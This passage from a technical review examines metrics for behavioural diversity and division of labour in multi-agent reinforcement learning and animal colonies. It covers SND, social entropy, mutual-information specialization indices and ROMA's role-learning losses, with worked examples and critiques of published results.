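The measured SND follows the formula closely. With six and eight agents, it is 0.04 below the formula's value, which is less than one standard deviation between seeds. Agents with the same goal still differ slightly, which should have raised SND. So if the shortfall is real, the distance between the two groups must have been smaller in the larger teams, roughly 1.35 instead of 1.49.

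HSE rose by more than the simple formulas predict. Eight agents all 1.43 apart would have an HSE of 4.29, not 5.21. Uneven distances can produce this kind of excess. Three agents at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line have an SND of 1.33 and an HSE of 2.58, while three agents all 1.33 apart have the same SND but an HSE of 2.11. HSE is higher for the agents on the line because the middle agent belongs to two overlapping clusters between thresholds 1 and 2, which keeps the entropy at 1 bit. With two goals, HSE rose although the number of jobs did not, probably because agents with the same goal differ slightly and each forms its own cluster at very low thresholds.

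SND has both of its properties because it never pairs an agent with itself. Balch considered and rejected a similar measure, an index of ethnic diversity from the American press, which gives the probability that two people drawn at random differ when the same person may be drawn twice. If SND allowed an agent to be its own partner, *n* equally distant agents would score *x*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows with *n*, and *n<sub>c</sub>* equal clusters would score *x*(*n<sub>c</sub>* − 1)/*n<sub>c</sub>*, which does not depend on *n*. In a large team, the two versions give practically the same score. Duplication therefore lowers SND mainly in small teams. With two equal groups, SND falls from *x* at two agents to 0.67*x* at four and 0.51*x* at fifty, and it never drops below 0.5*x*.

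The contrast with HSE is also limited, because the derivation assumes groups of equal size. If a team keeps one cook and adds identical servers, both scores fall. SND becomes 2*x*/*n*, and HSE becomes *x* times the entropy of a 1 to *n* − 1 split. With eight agents, SND is 0.25*x* and HSE is 0.54*x*.

### A score that penalizes every copy

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, were not concerned with teams. They train a population of agents that all attempt the same task separately, in the hope that a varied population will explore more. They describe each policy by a list φ of the actions it takes in a sample of states, and define the similarity of two policies as

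k(*i*, *j*) = exp(−‖φ<sub>i</sub> − φ<sub>j</sub>‖² / (2*l*²)).

The similarity between two policies is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they grow further apart. The analyst chooses the length-scale *l*, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The population's diversity is the determinant of the matrix of all these similarities. The determinant grows with the volume of a box whose edges represent the policies. When two policies are identical, their edges coincide, so both the volume and the determinant are zero.

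They object to a mean distance because moving clusters of identical agents further apart can make it arbitrarily large. Their example is a tiny task with five optimal policies, which lie at the corners and the centre of a square with sides of length 2. The mean distance between the five is 1.93. Replacing the central policy with a second copy of a corner policy leaves only four distinct policies, but the mean rises to 2.05, while the determinant drops to zero.

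Duplicate policies waste computing time in a population meant for exploration, but a team with a shared task may well need them. Two cooks and two servers have a determinant of zero, and so do four cooks, so the determinant cannot distinguish a two-way division of labour from none. The determinant also depends heavily on *l*. For four policies all 1 apart, it is 0.91 if *l* is 0.5, 0.17 if *l* is 1 and 0.006 if *l* is 2.

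### Three teams with the same SND

The objection about clusters still applies to SND. The following invented teams of four all have the same mean pairwise distance.

| Team | SND | HSE | Determinant, *l* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, 1.5 apart | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Three identical agents and an outlier 2 away | 1.0 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Four agents, all 1 apart | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 |

In the first team, which might be two cooks and two servers, four of the six pairs are 1.5 apart. In the second, three of the six pairs are 2 apart, as might happen if three agents do everything and one has learned to stand still. HSE does differ between the teams, but an outlier can't be inferred from the second team's score of 1.62, because a team of two identical cooks and two identical servers would have the same HSE if the cooks were 1.62 from the servers.

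Something similar occurs in the navigation results. The distances between four agents, three of which shared a goal, averaged 0.79. Eight agents split evenly between two goals had an SND of 0.81.

Bettini and colleagues suggest adding up each agent's distances to its teammates to measure how much that agent contributes to the team's diversity. In the second invented team, the outlier's total is 6 and everyone else's is 2, so the outlier is easy to identify. In the first and third teams, every agent's total is 3, so the totals do not distinguish two pairs from four different specialists, although the distance matrix does.

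Balch accepted the loss of information, arguing that a thermometer doesn't measure individual molecules but still helps people decide what to wear. That is fair if the score is used to rank teams. Claims about roles depend on which agents resemble each other, so studies should report the distance matrix with the score. If the team is too large for a readable matrix, they could show the tree diagram that Balch uses, in which branches join at the threshold where clusters merge.

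### Diversity and reward in two robot games

None of these scores takes the reward into account, so only experiments can show whether diversity is linked to performance. Balch's experiments found links in opposite directions. In simulated football, teams of four robots learned when to use each of three skills: going to the ball, getting behind it or dropping back. When all robots received the same reward for the team's goals, each of the ten teams ended up with a forward, one or two goalkeepers and one or two players that always tried to get behind the ball. These teams had an entropy of 1.5 bits, out of a possible 2, and beat a fixed opponent by six goals to four on average. When Balch rewarded the robots individually, every team ended up with four identical forwards. These teams had an entropy of 0 and lost by six goals to four on average.

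In a second task, robots collected coloured objects and took them to matching bins. The more diverse teams did worse at this task, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between HSE and performance. Balch suspects that the difference comes from the tasks, because football needs a team while a robot can forage alone.

Another possible explanation is that some of the diversity in the weaker foraging teams was left over from the start of training. The foragers began with random policies and were most diverse before they had learned anything. The footballers began without any preference between skills, so the differences between them must have arisen during training.

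### SND during training

Bettini and colleagues tracked SND on robot tasks while comparing separate networks with one shared network. Both designs received the same observations, without an agent index. The shared network has an SND of zero by definition.

In Different Size Joint Passage, a rigid bar connects a large robot and a small one. They must get through a wall with one wide gap and one narrow gap, and the order of both the robots and the gaps varies. The observations include the gaps' positions but not the sizes of the gaps or robots. Over three seeds, the separate networks learned to send each robot to the gap that fitted it, while the shared network never got the robots through. SND in the successful teams was positive but declined during training. Bettini and colleagues explain that the robots need to act differently only while they line up with the gaps and can act alike the rest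 of the time. Plotting the distance at each stage of a rollout would test this explanation.

The result is good evidence of functional differentiation, because the team fails when both robots have to use one policy. But this evidence comes from comparing two ways of training, and SND only confirms that the separate networks acted differently. The result also depends on what the robots observe, since a shared network given each robot's size as an input could in principle solve the task with an SND of zero. The decline in SND does not mean that the robots were losing their roles, because they kept the difference that the passage required.

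Asymmetric Payload Joint Passage uses two identical robots, an off-centre weight on the bar and a single gap. Both designs reached the maximum reward, again over three seeds, even though the separate networks had a clearly higher SND. The shared network could infer from its observations which end of the bar it was controlling and act accordingly. Bettini and colleagues then froze the trained policies and added random errors to the observations, running 50 episodes at each of ten noise levels. The shared network's reward fell faster as the noise increased, and the difference between the designs was statistically clear when the noise was strong.

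Without noise, one policy can handle both ends of the bar, so this experiment gives no reason to think that the team needs two. The noise test supports the narrower claim that a robot whose own network encodes its job depends less on accurate observations to work out what that job is. The physical robots in the narrow corridor also had trouble working out their jobs from inaccurate observations. The 50 episodes measure how much results vary between episodes, not between training runs, so they do not establish how often separate networks would perform better if someone repeated the training.

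Flocking in Wind adds a change in the task. A triangular robot and a round robot have to travel north at 0.5 metres per second while staying 1 metre apart. If the triangular robot goes in front, it shields the other from a headwind, and the team earns more. The experiment, with 11 seeds, went through four phases:

| Training iterations | Wind | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
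| 0 to 100 | None | Solve the task with SND of at most 0.5 | Solves the task |
| 100 to 400 | Blowing | Gradually learn to shield, while reward and SND rise | Does not learn to shield |
| 400 to 600 | None | Keep the formation, with no significant effect on reward | Performs as it did before the wind |
| From 600 | Blowing | Earn the maximum reward at once | Has no shielding skill to fall back on |

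Bettini and colleagues call the skill that survived the calm period "latent resilience". The reward curves of the two designs did not reveal it during that period, but SND differed between them. The difference between the robots did not help the team at the time, so someone looking at SND at iteration 500 could not have told whether it was a useful skill in reserve or a harmless habit that training had no reason to remove. The evidence that it was useful is that the team recovered immediately when the wind came back, after adapting slowly the first time. SND was also lower in the second windy period than in the first, although the team now earned the full reward from the start.

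The shielding depends on the triangular robot's body, but the policies had to differ because neither robot could observe its own shape, much as the robots at the wall could not observe their own size. Both experiments show that different policies can be necessary when robots have a particular set of observations, but they don't show that the task always requires different policies.

### Large teams and different tasks

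The cost of computing SND grows with the square of the team's size. In *Graph-SND*, one evaluation for 500 agents covered 124,750 pairs and took 15.5 seconds. A random tenth of the pairs took 1.55 seconds. During a training run with 100 agents, the score from a random tenth stayed close to the full score at every check. There is also a guarantee: if no distance exceeds *D* and the sample contains *m* pairs, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

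*D* √(ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)).

For 100 agents, a tenth of the pairs and a largest distance of 2, this comes to 0.12 at 95% confidence.

Bettini and colleagues mention that computing SND only within sub-groups, such as agents that are near each other, also saves time. The score then leaves out differences between groups, so it is zero if the agents within each group behave identically, even when the groups behave completely differently.

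Sampling does not help detect a lone specialist in a large team. If one goalkeeper is at distance 2 from each of 499 identical players, the team's SND is only 0.008. In the navigation task, agents trained separately for the same goal were about 0.07 apart, so ordinary variation between networks could easily mask the goalkeeper's effect on the score.

SND also has no natural scale across tasks. Zero has a clear meaning, but 0.8 does not. Occasionally one can calculate the SND a task calls for, though most tasks don't allow this. Bettini and colleagues describe a rowboat with two agents on each side, which turns best when the two sides push in opposite directions at full strength. Actions run from −1 to 1, so the two pairs should be 2 apart, and the formula for clusters gives an SND of 1.33.

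Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a method that adjusts the team's SND during training to seek higher reward. For three agents in goal navigation, SND settled at about 1.2 to 1.3 with three goals, about 0.8 with two and close to zero with one. When two of the three agents share a behaviour, only two of the three pairs differ, so going from three goals to two should reduce SND to two-thirds of its previous value, or 0.80 to 0.87, even if the jobs are just as distinct.

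Patel and Jerath also trained three agents to balance a package on a platform and move it to a goal, a task in which similar behaviour works best. In runs over five seeds without diversity control, SND rose during training while the reward fell, and performance collapsed with the heaviest package.

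## Measuring who does which task from records of behaviour

Two copies of one network have an SND of zero, even if one copy fills the pot for a whole rollout while the other serves. An analyst can detect that split by counting how often each agent did each task. The counts require no access to the agents' policies, so the same method works for robots, language models and animals. Biologists who study insect colonies have used it for years, and much of what is known about its weaknesses comes from their data.

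### From a table of counts to an index

The analyst starts with a table that records how many times each agent did each task, with one row per agent and one column per task. Gorelick and Bertram (2007), in *Quantifying division of labor*, argue that indices based on such a table best capture division of labour because they account for all individuals and tasks at once.

Dividing each cell by the total gives p(*i*, *t*), the share of all recorded work that consists of agent *i* doing task *t*. The row sums p(*i*) are the agents' shares of the work, and the column sums p(*t*) are the tasks' shares. If the choice of task has nothing to do with who is acting, p(*i*, *t*) equals p(*i*)p(*t*) in every cell. Mutual information measures how far the table departs from that:

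I = Σ p(*i*, *t*) log<sub>2</sub>[p(*i*, *t*) / (p(*i*)p(*t*))].

It also equals H(tasks) − H(tasks | agent), the uncertainty about which task was done minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows who did it. Its maximum depends on the numbers of agents and tasks. The index that Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues (2004) proposed in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology* therefore divides mutual information by an entropy, and it comes in three versions:

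- I / H(tasks) is the proportion of the uncertainty about the task that disappears once one knows the agent. It is 1 if every agent keeps to one task.
- I / H(agents) is the proportion of the uncertainty about the agent that disappears once one knows the task. It is 1 if every task belongs to one agent.
- I / √(H(agents) × H(tasks)) combines them and is 1 only if both conditions hold.

Suppose two kitchen agents do equal amounts of work. The first spends 80% of its work filling the pot and 20% serving, and the second does the reverse. The four combinations of agent and task then have proportions of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, whereas each would be 0.25 if task were independent of agent. Mutual information is 2 × 0.4 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.6) + 2 × 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.4) = 0.28 bits. The entropies of agent and task are both 1 bit, so all three versions of the index are 0.28.

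| Each agent's split between its main task and the other | Index |
|---|---|
| 100/0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 0.53 |
| 80/20 | 0.28 |
| 70/30 | 0.12 |
| 50/50 | 0 |

Most people would consider an agent a specialist if it spent four-fifths of its effort on one task, so an index of 0.28 indicates more specialization than it appears to.

The versions give different values when the numbers of agents and tasks differ. A team of two full-time cooks and two full-time servers has a mutual information of 1 bit, a task entropy of 1 bit and an agent entropy of 2 bits. Dividing the mutual information by task entropy gives 1, dividing it by agent entropy gives 0.5, and the combined index is 0.71. Every agent does only one job, so the lower values reflect only that two agents share each job.

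With hundreds of agents the effect is much larger. Santoro, Hartley and Lester (2019), in *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, recorded whether tagged wasps returned to the nest with fluid, wood pulp or flesh. For one colony of 317 wasps, they report 0.03 for "individual predicts task", 0.23 for "task predicts individual" and 0.09 overall. All three values have the same numerator, and the entropy of 317 wasps is far larger than that of three tasks, so 0.23 must be the value divided by the entropy of the tasks. By the definitions above, it measures how well the individual predicts the task, which is the reverse of its label. Comparing published values therefore requires checking the denominator rather than relying on the name.

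Interpreting these values also depends on the maximum they can reach. If all 317 wasps were equally active, the three loads were equally common and every wasp collected only one of them, the index divided by the entropy of the agents would be only 0.19, and the combined index 0.44. An overall value of 0.09 is weak specialization, but it is closer to the maximum than it would be if the maximum were 1.

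The wasps also show that specialization measured from counts may bring no benefit. Wasps whose loads differed most from the colony average tended to make fewer trips per day, and those more specialized than the colony median lived about 6% shorter lives. The link with trips was weak and did not appear in one of the three colonies, but it does not support the idea that specialists were more efficient.

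An analyst must also choose which tasks to use as the table's columns. Suppose two agents both make whole soups, one always at the left pot and the other always at the right. The index is 0 if the tasks are "fill" and "serve", but 1 if they are "left pot" and "right pot". Both tables are correct, but only the first shows whether the agents divide into cook and server.

### Whether waiting is a task

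Suppose one agent works at every time step and its partner always waits. If the analyst treats "working" and "waiting" as the two tasks, the table looks exactly like that of a cook and a server, and the index is 1. If the analyst drops waiting and divides the work into filling and serving, only one row has counts. Mutual information is then 0, and so is the version of the index that divides it by the entropy of the tasks. The other two versions become 0/0, because there is no uncertainty about who did the work.

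Undefined values occur in practice. Ramesh and Taborsky (2026), in *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, gave groups of ten cichlid fish two jobs at once, digging sand away from a shelter and driving off an egg predator in a transparent beaker. They could tell the fish apart only by size class, so the rows of their table were the two breeders and three classes of helper. The index was undefined in the 7 of 33 trials where no fish did either job, and also whenever one class did everything or the group did only one of the jobs. Two of the eleven groups had no value at all. Treating such trials as missing is reasonable, but it removes the cases in which one class did all the work, so an average over the remaining trials can overstate how well a typical group divides its labour.

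Some studies count inactivity as a task. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* (Crall, Gravish and colleagues, 2018) treated it as one of four bumblebee tasks, along with foraging, nursing and patrolling. In trained teams, this choice could determine the result. One of the two language models that Mao and Perrault trained mostly waited, so if an index counted waiting as a task and was positive, much of its value would come from that model's inactivity.

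Excluding waiting from the index can also be wrong. In the narrow corridor, the robot that gives way contributes to the task, because the other robot cannot pass unless it does. The safest course is to report the index with and without waiting, next to each agent's share of the completed work. If the two index values differ greatly, only an experiment can show whether the waiting was useful.

### How long the record is

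The index also depends on how many episodes are pooled into one table. Under the shared kitchen policy described earlier, each agent's starting position determines whether it cooks or serves, so the index within one episode is 1. If starting positions are random, each agent is the cook in about half the episodes, so a table that pools many episodes gives an index of about 0.

Both values of the index are correct, because the agents divide the labour within each episode but neither is consistently the cook across episodes. Each agent's task depends on where it starts. If the rows are relabelled as "the agent that started near the onions" and "the agent that started near the serving area", the pooled index returns to 1. If agent 1 happened to start near the onions in 75% of the episodes, the pooled index under the original labels would be 0.19, only because of the uneven starts.

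A very short record can make all-rounders look like specialists. If two agents each make whole soups but work half a cycle apart, one will often be filling a pot while the other serves. They look perfectly specialized over a few time steps, but the difference disappears over the whole episode.

Crall and colleagues tracked 1,717 worker bees in 19 colonies around the clock for up to two weeks. Measured specialization was significantly lower when they included data from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. than when they used daytime data alone. A plausible reason is that foragers stay in the nest at night and behave more like the other workers.

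A high index from one session is not enough to show division of labour, which requires a stable split of tasks. Some of the cichlid groups had an index close to 1, but the amount of work each size class did was hardly consistent across three trials at least a week apart. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if each class repeated its contribution exactly, averaged 0.18 for digging and 0.10 for defence. Studies of trained agents should therefore report both the average index within episodes and the index for all episodes pooled.

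Another approach uses the order of the acts. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, a simulation study, defines

D = *q* / (p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>²) − 1,

where *q* is the average probability that a worker repeats its previous task, and p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two tasks' shares of all acts. The denominator is the repetition rate expected by chance. The calculation leaves out workers that stay idle throughout. Random choice gives D = 0, and complete specialization gives 1 if the tasks are equally common. The maximum is lower if they are not: when one task makes up 75% of the acts, perfect specialists score only 1/0.625 − 1 = 0.6.

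D measures persistence, and it can be high even when the agents do not differ. If both agents cook throughout the first half of an episode and serve throughout the second, D is close to 1 while mutual information is 0. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* defines division of labour as consistency within individuals combined with variability between them, and acknowledges that it is difficult to capture both with a single metric. The study's four metrics gave similar results in its main simulations. It is less safe to assume that they would agree in trained teams, where agents can all change jobs at once.

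### Scores that arise by chance

Agents with no preferences still produce uneven tables when the record is short. If two agents choose at random between two tasks, and two acts are recorded for each, they appear completely specialized in one sample out of eight. In half of the samples, one agent repeats a task while the other does both, which gives a combined index of 0.35. Random choice alone gives an average index of 0.34 over all samples for which the index exists.

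The bias comes from estimating entropy. Wilke Lab's *Information theory*, an archived teaching page, notes that entropy and mutual information are difficult to estimate from counts without bias. The usual estimate of entropy is too low on average. The shortfall is larger for the entropy within each agent's row, which rests on fewer counts, so subtracting it from the entropy of the tasks leaves too much mutual information. For *n* agents, *m* tasks and *N* independent acts, a standard approximation to the excess is

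(*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits.

Eight agents, five tasks and 100 acts give 0.20 bits, or a combined index of about 0.08.

The excess can be as large as reported effects. Santoro and colleagues included wasps seen with at least five loads, and in a colony of 317 wasps, the index divided by the entropy of the tasks was 0.23. If 317 wasps with no preference had each been seen with exactly five loads, spread over three equally common types, this value would average about 0.22. Many of the wasps in the colony had more than five recorded loads, so chance explains less than this calculation suggests, but it could easily explain part of the value.

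To remedy this, the analyst randomly reassigns the recorded tasks among the agents, keeping each agent's number of acts and each task's total, and recomputes the index perhaps a thousand times. The measured value then has to exceed the shuffled ones. Crall and colleagues made a similar comparison for inequality in foraging, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all bees forage equally and approaches 1 when one bee does all the foraging. The colonies averaged 0.71, which was higher than both in simulations that spread the trips randomly over all bees and in simulations that spread them over the foragers alone. The second comparison is more demanding because it already allows for some bees not foraging at all.

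Acts within a rollout are not independent. A cook that has just put in one onion will probably put in another, so hundreds of acts may reflect only one decision about who cooks. If a coin toss decides which agent cooks in each episode, the pooled index averages 0.22 after four episodes and 0.08 after ten, however many soups the agents make per episode. To test whether a role belongs to a particular agent, the analyst should therefore swap the agents' labels for whole episodes instead of shuffling individual acts.

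### Counting actions instead of tasks

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers often have a log of actions but no list of tasks. In *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) defined "role diversity" by the agents' actions, their trajectories through the environment and their contributions to the result. Contributions concern how much each agent matters, which is a separate question from which task it does. Their theoretical analysis splits the error bound into three parts related to role diversity. They used the measure to judge whether a way of sharing parameters, communicating or assigning credit suited a given task, with experiments in SMAC and a set of simple games with moving particles.

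Actions and trajectories are easy to record, but neither shows which task an agent is doing. A cook and a server spend most of their time pressing the same four movement keys, even though their tasks differ. Two generalist agents in opposite halves of a kitchen follow different paths but do the same work. Later research treated actions and trajectories separately. The policy distances of Bettini and colleagues compare agents' actions, and the 2023 work on state distances compares their trajectories.

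Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) again use action distributions to measure roles in *MEAL*, a benchmark that trains a team of agents on long sequences of automatically generated Overcooked kitchens. Their main score is the number of soups delivered, divided by the most a single agent could deliver. They point out that this score can stay the same while the agents swap roles or one of them takes over all the work. To measure how much the agents differ, they compute a heterogeneity index, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two agents' action distributions in a kitchen, averaged over all pairs of agents and then over kitchens.

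For two equally active agents, Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits equals the mutual information between agent and action. The heterogeneity index of such a pair is therefore the division-of-labour index normalized by the entropy of the agents, with actions in place of tasks. Tomilin and colleagues describe the maximum of 1 as full specialization, for instance one agent cooking while the other plates and delivers. But a pair scores 1 only if the agents have no action in common, so this pair would score below 1 because both agents have to walk.

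The results give more reason to doubt that heterogeneity measures job-sharing. Plain fine-tuning, which trains on each new kitchen without protecting what the team learned before, had the highest heterogeneity of the methods compared, but it delivered 0.05 of the single-agent optimum in the easiest kitchens. Heterogeneity also did not depend on the difficulty level, although an index of job-sharing should probably rise in the hardest kitchens, where walls often make it impossible for one agent to cook alone.

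Tomilin and colleagues also tracked how much heterogeneity a team loses after it moves on to other kitchens. They take the heterogeneity at the end of training on a kitchen, compute the relative drop at each later check, and average the drops, giving earlier ones more weight. They do the same for deliveries. In the table, 0 means no loss. The first three methods all penalize changes to network weights that mattered for earlier kitchens.

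| Method, easiest kitchens | Loss of heterogeneity | Loss of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Online EWC | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| MAS | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude from the two EWC methods that agents can keep delivering soup while their cooperative strategy changes. The agents' actions did become more alike while deliveries held steady, but it is less certain that the division of jobs changed. If the cook and the server exchange jobs, the divergence between them stays the same, so the index can't detect the most obvious kind of reorganization. The loss is also relative, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

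The fine-tuning row is the hardest to reconcile with heterogeneity as a measure of coordination. Tomilin and colleagues say that performance and coordination collapse together in that case, but heterogeneity did not fall (a loss of 0.00) even though deliveries almost vanished. Two agents that wander uselessly in different ways would produce this result.

One variant of the benchmark would allow a better test. Its rules forbid one agent from picking up plates and the other from picking up onions, so the division of labour is known in advance. Computing the index on this variant would show what value it takes when one agent cooks and the other serves. Counting the onions each agent loads and the soups each serves would be better still, because those counts could also show when the agents swap jobs.

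### When one agent does nearly everything

The index can be high even when one agent does almost all the work. Suppose one kitchen agent loads every onion and serves every soup, while its partner only fetches dishes and performs one act in a hundred. If the first agent never fetches a dish, only one agent does each task, so the index divided by the entropy of the agents is 1.

Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, pair the index with a second score to expose such cases. They trained populations of networks to fill in missing parts of images from six domains, such as faces, flowers and aerial photographs. For each image, the "expert" is the network with the lowest error. Specialization and utilization are then

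Sp = I(expert, domain) / min{H(expert), H(domain)} and U = H(expert) / log *K*,

where *K* is the number of networks and the logarithm has the same base as the entropies. Utilization is 1 if every network is the expert equally often and 0 if one network always is. Dividing by the smaller entropy always selects the higher of the two one-sided indices, so specialization can be close to 1 in a very lopsided population. With six networks and six equally common domains, one network might be best on five domains and another on the sixth. Specialization is then 1, but utilization is only 0.25. In the kitchen with the part-time dish fetcher, specialization is 1 and utilization 0.08.

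Utilization helps identify idle agents only if the analyst counts completed work. If the analyst instead counts every time step and treats waiting as a task, a working agent and an idle one each account for half of the record, and both scores are 1.

Davtyan and colleagues calculate both scores from how well each network performs alone, regardless of which network received an image. The scores therefore measure which network is best at what. The equivalent in a kitchen would be to test each agent on each job instead of recording a rollout. They also have evidence that the specialization was useful. Populations that divided the images by content did better than a single generalist, while populations trained on random shares did worse. The even spread of work should be interpreted more cautiously, because every learned router (the component that assigns images to networks) was trained with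 a small penalty for departing from equal shares.

### An index built from the method's own variable

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, introduced an algorithm and an index together. Several learners make predictions in an environment that switches between regimes, such as clear, cloudy and stormy weather. In each round only the most successful learner updates its beliefs. It also raises its "niche affinity" α for the current regime, a list of *R* numbers that add up to 1 and start out equal. The specialization index of a learner is

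SI = 1 − H(α) / log *R*,

which is 0 when α is spread evenly and 1 when it rests on one regime.

Across six real datasets, including cryptocurrency prices and urban traffic, the index averaged 0.75. It stayed above 0.30 without the optional bonus for winning in an agent's preferred regime, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline. Standard MARL methods scored below 0.20. Li concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists, and that the new algorithm outperforms the MARL methods at this by a factor of 4.3.

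That comparison favours the new algorithm unless the index measures the same thing for both sides. Li's algorithm maintains a niche affinity, α, for each learner and is designed to shift it towards regimes in which the learner wins. An ordinary MARL learner has no such variable, so its score depends on what is used in place of α. A fairer test would ignore α and build the same table of wins by learner and regime for every method. The paper's other index is closer to this because it uses how often a learner chooses each prediction method, which can be recorded for any learner.

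The specialization index would have another weakness even if all methods had an α. It describes one learner at a time, so four learners that all concentrate on clear weather would each score 1, even though the mutual information between learner and regime would be 0. Li states in a proposition that the index goes to zero when one regime dominates. However, Li acknowledges in the proof that each learner's index is then high, and reaches zero by redefining specialization as learners concentrating on different regimes. That definition is better for a team, but the reported index does not implement it.

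### Policies and records compared

The following cases show that policy distances and task records miss different things. The task index refers to work within one episode unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Case | Policy distance | Task index |
|---|---|---|
| A cook and a server with separate networks | Positive if their policies differ on the sampled observations | 1 |
| One shared policy, with jobs set by random starting positions | 0 | 1 within an episode, about 0 over many episodes |
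| Two all-rounders that take different routes | Positive | 0 |
| Two robots that do the same job in separate rooms, with networks that differ on unfamiliar observations | Positive | 0 |
| A worker and an idler with separate networks | Usually large | 1 if waiting is a task; 0 or undefined if not |
| Two agents that make whole soups at different pots | Depends on whether they would choose different pots from the same position | 0 for filling and serving, 1 for left pot and right pot |
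| A team that would do worse if its agents were alike | Does not measure this | Does not measure this |

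## ROMA: learning roles as hidden variables

Policy distances and task counts describe a team after training. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), short for role-oriented multi-agent reinforcement learning, instead builds roles into the agents' networks. Each role is a list of three numbers that a network computes from what the agent currently observes, and these numbers determine part of the network that chooses the agent's actions. The roles are hidden, or latent, variables because neither the environment nor the designer supplies their values. Anyone can read off each agent's role at every time step, but showing that the numbers correspond to jobs in the team takes further evidence.

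### From observation to action

ROMA extends QMIX, a common training method for teams with a shared reward. In QMIX, each agent has a value network that scores every available action, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action except when exploring. All agents normally share the weights of this network. During training, a separate mixing network combines the scores of the agents' chosen actions into one estimate, Q<sub>tot</sub>, of the team's future reward. Raising one agent's score never lowers Q<sub>tot</sub>, so if each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, their joint action also has the highest Q<sub>tot</sub>. The mixing network can use the full state of the game, but the agents don't need this network after training.

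ROMA changes the value network. At each time step:

1. A role encoder, a small network with 12 hidden units, turns the agent's observation *o<sub>i</sub>* into the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a three-dimensional role space.
2. The program draws a role ρ<sub>i</sub> from that distribution.
3. A role decoder, also with 12 hidden units, turns ρ<sub>i</sub> into the weights of the last layer of the agent's value network.
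4. The value network scores the actions. All agents share its earlier layers, which include a recurrent layer that carries information over from previous time steps.

All agents also share the encoder and the decoder, so two agents with the same observation have the same distribution over roles. Any lasting difference between them must come from their current or earlier observations. Bettini and colleagues call this apparent heterogeneity.

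Training minimizes a sum of three losses,

L = L<sub>TD</sub> + λ<sub>I</sub> L<sub>I</sub> + λ<sub>D</sub> L<sub>D</sub>.

L<sub>TD</sub> is the usual error in this kind of learning, the squared difference between Q<sub>tot</sub> and the sum of the reward received and the discounted Q<sub>tot</sub> of the next time step. L<sub>I</sub> and L<sub>D</sub> concern the roles. Wang and colleagues chose the weights of these two terms by grid search and used λ<sub>I</sub> = 0.0001 and λ<sub>D</sub> = 0.01 in all experiments.

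### Roles that an agent's past can predict

A role that depends on the current observation could change at every time step and make learning unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore want roles to be identifiable from an agent's longer-term behaviour. Their objective is the mutual information I(ρ<sub>i</sub>; τ<sub>i</sub> | *o<sub>i</sub>*) between the agent's role and its history τ<sub>i</sub> of past observations and actions, given the current observation. They cannot compute this directly, so they train another network *q*, the trajectory encoder, to predict the role from the history. Any such predictor gives a lower bound:

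I(ρ<sub>i</sub>; τ<sub>i</sub> | *o<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ E[log *q*(ρ<sub>i</sub> | τ<sub>i</sub>, *o<sub>i</sub>*) − log *p*(ρ<sub>i</sub> | *o<sub>i</sub>*)],

where *p* is the distribution from the role encoder. Raising this bound amounts to lowering the identifiability loss

L<sub>I</sub> = E[KL(*p*(ρ<sub>i</sub> | *o<sub>i</sub>*) ‖ *q*(ρ<sub>i</sub> | τ<sub>i</sub>, *o<sub>i</sub>*))].

In the kitchen, the loss would be small if an agent that had been carrying onions kept the role the trajectory encoder has learned to associate with that task.

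Wang and colleagues set out to maximize the mutual information between an agent's role and its history, given its current observation. But the role encoder receives only the current observation, so once that observation is known, the history cannot add any information about the role. The mutual information is therefore exactly zero, whatever the agents learn. The appendix uses this independence as a step in deriving the loss.

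L<sub>I</sub> can still affect training, depending on what the trajectory encoder receives. In the formula, it receives the current observation as well as the history, so it could ignore the history and copy the role encoder. The appendix describes its input as the state of the value network's recurrent layer after the last time step. If that state does not yet include the current observation, the trajectory encoder has to predict the role from the past alone, and the loss penalizes abrupt changes of role, which would fit its stated purpose. But the loss would also be zero if every agent always had the same role, so L<sub>I</sub> can keep roles steady without creating distinct roles.

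### Similar roles or different histories

The specialization loss, L<sub>D</sub>, compares agents in pairs. The idea is that two agents should either have similar roles or behave quite differently. Since nobody knows in advance which agents belong together, Wang and colleagues train a further network *d*, which takes two agents' histories and outputs a dissimilarity. For every pair they require

I(ρ<sub>i</sub>; τ<sub>j</sub> | *o<sub>j</sub>*) + *d*(τ<sub>i</sub>, τ<sub>j</sub>) > *U*.

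The mutual information term is high if agent *j*'s history predicts agent *i*'s role, which indicates that their roles match. Wang and colleagues rescale both terms to run from 0 to 1 and set *U* to 1, so a pair without matching roles needs a high dissimilarity. To stop *d* from declaring every pair dissimilar, they also want as few non-zero dissimilarities as possible. Counting them does not give a usable gradient, so the loss contains the Frobenius norm ‖*D*‖, which is the square root of the sum of all squared dissimilarities:

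L<sub>D</sub> = E[‖*D*‖ − Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> min{log *q*(ρ<sub>i</sub> | τ<sub>j</sub>, *o<sub>j</sub>*) + *d*(τ<sub>i</sub>, τ<sub>j</sub>), *U*}].

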